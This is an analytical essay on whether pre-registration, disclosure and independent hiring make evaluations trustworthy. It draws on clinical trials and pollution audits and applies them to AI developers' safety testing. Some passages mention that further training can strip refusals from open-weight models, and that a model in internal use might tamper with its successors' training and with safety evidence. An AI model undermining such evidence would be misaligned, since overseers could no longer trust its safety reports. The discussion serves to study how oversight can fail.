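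The absence of a known attack would not show that the release was safe. An expected 2,000 deaths could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills two million people, in which case the release would look harmless 999 times out of 1,000.

### How Meta justified its open models in 2026

Meta released two open-weight models in the second half of 2026: Muse Glimmer on 10 August and the much larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer against its own safety framework for open-weight models. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open models, and announced that the model had passed release criteria derived from the framework.

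Meta's reports on closed models in the same family show how much depends on those criteria. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the model reached the "high risk" threshold before mitigations. Meta released it because it judged that several layers of safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* makes a similar argument for another closed version, which people use through a chat service. Tests without safeguards could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology, but Meta concluded that its mitigations were enough.

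That argument doesn't apply to published weights. An attacker who has downloaded a model can bypass any filter that runs on the developer's computers, and OpenAI's study showed that further training can remove almost all of a model's refusals. Extra safety training may stop casual misuse, but it reveals little about the worst case. Passing Meta's criteria would be strong evidence if Meta had first trained the refusals out and tried to make the model dangerous, as OpenAI did, but weak evidence if Meta applied the criteria only to the model as released.

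Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, and Alexandr Wang, who runs its AI unit, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. In August, SiliconANGLE reported Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let it define the safety criteria for the company's models. The board is separate from the team that builds the models, but it is still part of the company that wants to release them.

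Meta describes Muse Spark Open as the most powerful open-weight model any American company has released. The next developer to argue that its model adds little to what attackers can already download will be able to compare it with Muse Spark Open.

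## Does fixing tests and thresholds in advance help?

Fixing the plan in advance helps because it removes choices a researcher could otherwise make after seeing the results. Someone who measures ten unrelated outcomes of a useless drug has about a 22% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit in at least one of them (1 − 0.975¹⁰, since each has a 2.5% chance of favouring the drug by luck). If the researcher has to name one outcome beforehand, the chance is 2.5%. Naming the analysis in advance rules out switches like the one that rescued the two failed desvenlafaxine trials. A pass mark published in advance would have let outsiders check OpenAI's decision that gpt-oss was below High.

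Pre-registration does not fix a badly chosen question or a weak test. In the earlier example, where 10% of systems were unsafe, the test caught 80% of the unsafe ones, and an honest pass cut the risk to 2.3%. Suppose the developer instead registers a test that catches only 20% of unsafe systems, runs it once and reports everything. A pass then cuts the risk only to 8.6%. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also committed to his investigation in advance, and the judge still gained nothing from it.

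An AI developer testing for danger often has a reason not to try very hard, so its plan also has to specify how much effort it will make, including the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

### Fifty-five heart trials

Trials in heart medicine provide some striking evidence on registration. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Each cost more than $500,000 a year and had published its main results. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

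All of the later teams had entered their outcomes in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, before publishing, but none of the earlier teams had. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had shown a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If those researchers had been able to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, close to the old rate. This is better evidence than the drop itself because it compares two ways of reporting the same trials.

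Other changes around 2000, besides registration, could also have caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin could dismiss some of them. The later trials didn't test treatments against tougher alternatives, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Companies also still had influence, since they had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones, and it may prefer to fund trials whose answer is truly uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the drop.

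Many of the earlier trials measured outcomes like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate. If we count only the listed trials whose main outcome was death or an event such as a heart attack, roughly 7 of 14 earlier trials succeeded, compared with 1 of 21 later ones, so easier outcomes don't explain the drop in successes.

The other check is less favorable to registration. At least 11 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when a law created the registry, so their researchers can't have registered them before they began. The researchers may have registered the trials before anyone saw the results, which would still have prevented switching outcomes. Or they may have chosen a main outcome years earlier in a private plan and kept to it, in which case the registry gets credit for something they were already doing.

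### Papers accepted before the results

Some psychology journals go further than registration by offering registered reports, for which reviewers assess the plan and editors decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Editors therefore can't favor positive findings when choosing what to publish, and authors aren't tempted to produce them to get published.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

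Scheel and colleagues suggest that less selective publication and fewer false positives are plausibly part of the explanation. But psychologists may also choose the format for ideas they doubt or to repeat a disputed experiment, and those studies would fail more often in any format. A random sample of ordinary papers doesn't control for this. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to match registered reports closely with standard papers, and noted that there had been relatively little evidence on whether the format was working as intended.

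The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies tend to have low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. If every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of confirming it, 80% of the results would be positive. A rate of 96% from weaker studies means that many negative results were left unreported or turned into positive ones. Selection therefore explains some of the gap, though nobody can say how much.

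Neither comparison isolates companies with a product to sell. Kaplan and Irvin warn that their conclusions may not apply to industry-sponsored trials. But Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller among trials registered in advance, which suggests that registration restrains sponsors too.

### A law against vanishing studies

European Union food law also addresses studies that companies commission and then never mention. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), a company that starts a study to support an application, for example to sell a pesticide, must notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) without delay. The company must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must separately report the same studies, so EFSA can compare the two lists.

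Once a company has notified the authorities of a study, it can't easily drop it. If it leaves the study out without a valid reason, its application is inadmissible. It can apply again with all the studies included, but the authorities will start checking the new application only six months after they receive the studies. The same delay applies if the company submits a study that it never notified. For a company waiting to sell a product, six months of lost sales may be a stronger incentive to comply than a modest fine.

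Under the rule, the regulator knows which studies exist, so it can much more easily draw the inference from silence that Grossman and Milgrom described. But a title and a scope are much less than a pre-registered plan, because the company doesn't have to say how it will analyse the data or what would count as failure. For a new product, the company also designs the studies itself. It has to submit its planned designs for public consultation by EFSA only when it wants to renew an existing approval.

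The public also sees less than the regulator. EFSA publishes the list only after it has received an application and decided which parts of the studies to disclose. If the early results are so bad that a company gives up, the studies can stay hidden, even though they might matter to anyone selling a similar product.

The law has a separate remedy for the weak test. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission publicly funded studies to verify the evidence. The law's preamble mentions a citizens' petition against the weedkiller glyphosate and public concern that assessments relied mainly on industry studies.

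It is hard to say how well this works. According to EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023), the member state handling a pesticide application checks whether the company complied and applies the six-month penalty, using information that EFSA shares strictly on a need-to-know basis. There seem to be no public figures on how often companies break the rule, and no comparison like Kaplan and Irvin's to show whether the submitted studies are now less favourable to the products.

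An AI version would need some adjustment because pesticide studies can take months, while a developer may run automated tests on dozens of versions of a model in a week. A sensible rule might cover only tests that the developer means to use in a release decision and any test it gives to an outside evaluator. The evaluator could file a second notice, as the European laboratories do.

### Thresholds that the developer can rewrite

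AI developers already state some thresholds in advance. The difficulty is that they can also change them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the original commitment as one to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

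In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to doing the latter on its own. For its most capable models, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

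Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Government action had been slow. Some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, and if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

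As with the colliders and other risky projects, the argument about rivals works only if the rivals would very likely cause the same harm anyway. Ambiguous test results are a problem, but they don't by themselves favour a weaker commitment. If tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can assume it has, as Anthropic says it had been doing.

The main objection is that a commitment matters most when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, and that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar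 ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it also means that the promise was never as firm as many readers thought, and they should give other developers' thresholds correspondingly less weight.

The February rewrite got the attention, but Anthropic has adjusted its tests and thresholds many times.

| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with an overall argument that a model is far enough from the threshold |
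| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its "ASL-3" security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Replaced the general commitment to pause with conditional ones |
| April 2026 | Clarified its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research |
| May 2026 | Revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again |

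The May 2025 change was small but awkwardly timed. Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it narrowed the standard just as the company had to meet it. Its reasons were plausible (few employees could steal a model, and theft wasn't the main danger at that level), but a company that had found the standard too hard to meet could have given the same ones.

A developer can still meet a threshold after making it harder to cross. In July, Anthropic changed its AI research threshold so that a model that had sped up research would no longer count if overall progress was merely steady. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced in November that it had met the threshold anyway.

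Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose such changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to look after the public interest. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The list lets outsiders see what changed, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's private biology thresholds. But Anthropic doesn't have to give advance notice, so it can change a threshold after learning how its newest model scores.

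OpenAI and Meta also write their own criteria. OpenAI already had preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability when Constantin (2026) reported the planned rewrite on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but two weeks later the company still judged Astra by the existing Critical threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* notes that this threshold had been theoretical until then and that OpenAI expected the extra safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. A threshold written 16 months earlier therefore worked against the company's interests to some extent. If OpenAI had finished the rewrite first, nobody outside could have been sure that it hadn't set the new threshold to suit Astra's scores.

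A developer could easily remove that doubt by applying each new version only to models it hasn't begun to test. It could still correct a bad threshold, but the old one would apply to the model that had reached it.

### How long the testers get

Fixing tests in advance helps little if the evaluator has no time to run them. OpenAI allowed 14 business days for extra tests on gpt-oss, which was too short for slow experiments. Haste can weaken in-house tests too. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best. One round had also finished three days late. The company then extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. The longer interval probably makes each round better, but a model can change a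 lot in six months.

Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The results may still be useful for judging the newer models, but mostly as a minimum estimate of how much they would help an attacker, since a stronger model should help at least as much.

Whether outside review comes before the decision also matters. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report and decide what to do about the model before the board receives the report. When the policy calls for a formal outside review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their comments can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but usually come too late to affect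 the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's own review, and may later require this. Even then, the chief executive would already have decided, except when the case for going ahead rests heavily on what rivals are doing. In that case, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

An important decision often comes before release, because the developer's own staff may start using a model long before customers do. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Employees can go on using the model in the meantime. The policy itself warns that a model widely used inside an AI company might be able to interfere with how the company trains its successors and with the evidence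 the company uses to judge their safety. Tests run after months of internal use may therefore rely on evidence that the model has had a chance to alter.

In late 2026, both companies moved their checks to an earlier stage. In November, OpenAI described separate stages for research, internal use and outside release, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same post, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

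Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and some attempts by experts to misuse the model, but even 60 days would be too short for a three-month trial with novices in a laboratory. Competition presumably explains much of the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial when only a few months separate the leading American companies. Anthropic did accept a delay of that length before training its next model, and said it had used the time to move staff to security work.

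A company can shorten a waiting period it set for itself, just as it can rewrite a threshold. Amodei has proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

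## Does disclosing the interest help?

If a researcher discloses who paid for a study, readers can tell which error would have suited the sponsor, but not whether anyone made it. They can check the conclusion themselves if the full results are disclosed too, and they can judge how suspicious to be if they know what the published report leaves out.

In the earlier example, where 10% of systems are unsafe, a system that passes on its only try has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and one whose pass was picked from three tries has a 5.1% chance. Suppose a reader knows only that the tester wanted a pass, and thinks one try and three tries are equally likely. She should put the risk at about 3.8%, which is too high if the developer tried once and too low if it tried three times. If she can accept a risk of up to 4.8%, as she could when the possible loss was 20, she will go ahead in both cases, even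 though the risk after three tries is above her limit. If she were told the number of tries, she would go ahead only when there was one.

METR disclosed that OpenAI had it remove a passage from its gpt-oss review, which helps in a similar way. Readers can't see the passage, which compared two versions of the study, but they know to be careful about anything that might have changed between the two versions.

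Disclosure rules in science mostly cover funding and personal interests, and most of the experiments test those too.

### What doctors do with a funder's name

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues approached about 500 doctors, of whom 269 took part. The doctors read abstracts of trials of three made-up drugs. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as blinding, sample size and dropout rate. Each abstract named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the American government's medical research agency), or gave no funder.

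The doctors rightly trusted the more rigorous trials more. But at every level of rigour, they had less confidence in a company-funded trial and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They even rated its methods as less rigorous. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician.

MDedge reported that the doctors were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one, and 32% less likely if a company had paid. These figures look like reductions in the odds rather than the probability. If half the doctors would otherwise have prescribed the drug, cutting the odds by 32% would leave about 40% of them willing, while cutting the probability by 32% would leave 34%. Either way, company funding reduced doctors' willingness to prescribe nearly as much as a drop from medium to low rigour did.

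The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures (*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, NEJM, 2012), so they may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give.

Two later experiments, whose purpose was hidden from participants, found no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave each of 354 French family doctors one abstract from a real company-funded trial with a favourable conclusion. Naming the funder raised the doctors' confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while naming both the funder and the authors' ties to industry lowered it by 0.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was large enough to detect only a big effect, and the second result is compatible with a fall of up to 1.3 points.

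Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. The average rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the abstract declared a company grant and 4.76 when it didn't, even though the same psychiatrists strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10) that a company can influence a study's results. They rated the trial 0.81 points lower when the new drug beat the old one, but declaring the grant made no difference to this either.

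### Reviewers who thought they could correct for it

The largest experiment, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), used 1,480 manuscripts that the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* received between 2014 and 2018. The journal's 838 reviewers didn't know who had written the papers. For each paper, the researchers sent the authors' declarations of interest to only some of the reviewers.

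The main analysis covered the 888 manuscripts with at least one reviewer who saw the declarations and at least one who didn't. Reviewers who saw them gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the scores were 2.96 and 2.85, so the declarations didn't make reviewers harsher. Editors had earlier told researchers that a difference of about 0.4 points would change their decision on a paper, and the experiment was easily large enough to detect a difference that size.

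In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the declarations remembered seeing them. Reviewers also said that conflicts of interest mattered and that they could correct for them.

The journal's broad definition of a conflict explains part of this result. Its form required authors to declare any outside grant, and only 115 of the 525 papers with declared conflicts reported money from a company, while 140 reported government funding, which gives a reviewer little reason to mark a paper down. But the 115 papers with company money also got almost identical scores, 2.88 with the declaration and 2.85 without. That subgroup is small, though a reduction of more than about a quarter of a point is unlikely.

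John and colleagues suggest that reviewers don't know what to do about a declared conflict of interest, because nobody has told them whether to reject the paper, check the methods more closely or ask for another expert. They propose that editors could send a paper with a serious conflict to an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods. This seems more promising than relying on each reader to judge how much less to trust the findings.

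### Exaggerating to people who have been warned

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. The 147 students were either advisers, who examined each jar closely, or estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators received an adviser's written suggestion before guessing the jar's value, and earned more for an accurate guess. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name gives the full results.

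Estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and they earned more when they were accurate. Each estimator had advice from an adviser. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
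|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, so their guesses rose and their errors grew. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

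The evidence that advisers exaggerated is stronger than the evidence that estimators corrected too little. The estimators' extra discounting was not statistically significant, and their loss of earnings was only borderline significant (p = 0.052). The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their estimates closer to the true values.

Cain's follow-up with 261 people avoided that problem by using real houses in Pittsburgh, which people could value fairly accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000. This time the warning made estimators discount the advice significantly more, yet Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings in much the same way as before. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping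 a Clean Reputation*, which used a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, also concluded that compulsory disclosure can make things worse.

Other laboratories have found that disclosure helps, and Cain and Banker discuss three of their studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). Koch and Schmidt found less bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found less when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found less when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell that an adviser was lying. In Church and Kuang's experiment, for example, the system automatically punished every liar once the listener had asked for sanctions. Cain is defending his own results, but the objection is reasonable,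 and Church and Kuang acknowledged the limitation.

Whether disclosure makes a developer's safety report more honest may depend on whether outsiders can check the report. If it makes a specific claim about a model with published weights, outsiders can repeat the test and embarrass the developer if the claim is wrong, so disclosure may encourage honesty. But if the developer stopped eliciting a closed model's abilities too early, it can always say that the effort seemed sufficient. It may believe this, and Cain and Banker consider such sincere bias the more common problem with conflicts of interest.

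### Should equally good work count for less?

Kesselheim and colleagues were worried by their finding. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, they thought a trial's rigour should matter more to its credibility than its funding. Companies pay for many large and careful trials, and patients lose out if doctors ignore good evidence for a drug. If readers marked down every company-funded trial by the same amount, companies would also have little reason to improve their trials.

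The opposing argument is that two trials can look equally rigorous even when one of them is the most favorable of several. A reader can see that a company blinded its patients properly, but not that it ran two other trials and never published them. Oostrom found that sponsored trials of psychiatric drugs reported effects 49% larger than independent ones, so a reader who saw only the sponsored result would have to cut it by about a third to match the independent one.

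I think the second argument is stronger, but it supports discounting a sponsored result only for what the reader can't see. Unpublished trials accounted for more than half of Oostrom's gap, so if the independent estimate stayed the same, a reader with access to every trial would need to cut the sponsored result by less than a fifth. Pre-registration should reduce the discount further, and a result that hurts the sponsor may need none.

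*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, recommends using disclosures in a similar way. It treats a conflict of interest as a risk of influence, not proof of wrongdoing, and as useful context for judging matters such as the choice of comparator and selective reporting. A reader who learns that a company paid for a trial should check whether the rival drug was given at a proper dose before deciding how much to trust the result.

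Disclosure also helps people who study many papers at once. Cochrane could compare sponsored trials with others only because it could find out who had paid for them. John and colleagues mention this benefit, and add that researchers who know they will have to declare a conflict may avoid it or tone down their claims.

These benefits depend on people declaring their interests accurately, and many don't. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* checked the declarations of 247 American doctors who had written studies of a surgical implant. Companies had paid 149 of them more than $100 over three years. Only 28 of the 149 declared a conflict, and 101 stated that they had none. Many of the undeclared payments were under $1,000, so not all of these doctors hid a serious interest.

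*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found better disclosure in studies of drugs for bowel disease. Of 116 authors with relevant payments, 89 disclosed them all and 15 disclosed none. American companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database, so authors' disclosures can be checked against it. Someone reading an AI evaluation usually has to rely on the evaluator's own disclosure.

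### OpenAI and the maths test it paid for

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored below 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation, had built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI. It disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and until then the benchmark had looked like an independent test.

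Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a complaint that most of them had thought only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said a contract had limited what could be disclosed, but accepted that Epoch AI should have insisted on being open with the contributors.

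He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but only verbally. The access matters more than the funding, because a company that pays for a test but never sees the questions has few ways to inflate its score. If it has the problems and solutions, it could train on them, or leave them out of training and still use them to choose the version of a model that scores best.

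None of this shows that OpenAI did either. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a holdout set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. He added that Epoch AI was still developing this set. Besiroglu had cited the same set as the safeguard that made independent checks possible, but it couldn't yet be used to confirm the score at the time of the announcement.

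A holdout can also miss a modest advantage. If a model can solve 25% of problems like those in a 50-problem holdout, its score on the holdout will typically be off by about six percentage points by chance. A model that scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 19% on the others might have benefited from the access or just been unlucky.

Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that when it first announced its partnership with OpenAI, it hadn't explained who owned the problems or who could see them. It promised that in future it would disclose industry funding and data access to the public from the outset, and to contributors before they took part. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems, so these promises would apply to the same sponsor.

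The promise to contributors is probably the more valuable one, because a mathematician who objects to working for OpenAI can refuse before writing a problem but can't take the problem back afterwards. Readers of a benchmark score can change their minds later. But if OpenAI had needed the score to justify publishing a model's weights, an explanation weeks after the release would have come too late.

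### What to do with "32%"

The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, was last updated in November 2026 and is much more specific than a general statement about industry support. OpenAI employees, giving from their own holdings, supplied 6% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and Anthropic employees supplied 32%. Transluce describes all of this money as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from AI developers as organisations, and as of that update it had carried out no paid evaluations.

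If every donor from Anthropic stopped giving, Transluce would lose income equal to 32% of its 2025 revenue, compared with about 6% if the OpenAI donors stopped. These shares measure what Transluce could lose, not bias, so a reader shouldn't discount its findings about Anthropic by 32%. But a reader might look harder at a favourable report on Anthropic than at one on OpenAI, and give extra weight to a damaging report on Anthropic.

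Even this is uncertain, because employees may donate because they want somebody to test their employer severely. The risk also depends on how many donors there are, which the percentage alone doesn't show. Fifty people who each give a little are unlikely to withdraw together over one report, but a single donor who supplied the whole 32% could do a lot of damage by leaving.

Transluce's definitions affect the number too. It counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. Somebody who left Anthropic in March with a large shareholding and donated in April would not count, though they would still gain if the company did well. The figures also cover a whole financial year, so a reader of an evaluation from December 2026 has to rely on percentages for 2025.

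The policy fills some of these gaps by requiring disclosures for each evaluation. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it says whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. It also discloses any free computing credits it used. It bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, so readers don't have to correct for that conflict themselves. Transluce designed the policy to meet a requirement of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

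The figures will become more useful if Transluce keeps publishing them. If the share from Anthropic employees rose from 32% to 60% while Transluce's reports on Anthropic became milder, readers would have a reason to ask for the underlying tests. The reports might be milder because the models had become safer, which someone else could check by rerunning the tests.

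## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves it in place, and readers have to correct for it. A regulator can instead try to weaken the conflict by changing who hires the evaluator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest experiment on the subject, which tested this approach with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

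### Clean readings for sale

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, the system had good safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants had reason to fear a bad report, because in the year before the experiment the regulator cut off the utilities of about one in ten plants in the sample.

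Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant (most of the sample) cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
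- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants carried on as before. Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants to check how honest the old system was. For soot and dust, the plants' own auditors had reported 93% of readings within the legal limit, with 73% of all readings just below it. The colleges' own readings put 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

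The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders, since an honest audit was most likely to bring severe penalties for the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded it tenfold.

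The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, their estimate of the fall shrank to 0.11.

### Which part did the work?

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, and there were too few plants to test the parts separately, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Even a much larger experiment might have found that each part did little alone, because the parts depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it can choose a lenient one even when the fee is flat. Rechecks are also less effective in that case, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. If nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can take a bribe or keep a higher fee without doing the work. An auditor the regulator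 assigns at random can't do the job if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

Two findings suggest what the separate parts of the new system contributed, though neither comes from the random assignment. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old one, just as the accuracy bonuses began. The bonuses can't explain the whole difference, because auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the bonuses. The rechecks probably mattered too. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there as well.

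Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to see the reform's weaknesses, since the colleges could eventually collude with the auditors.

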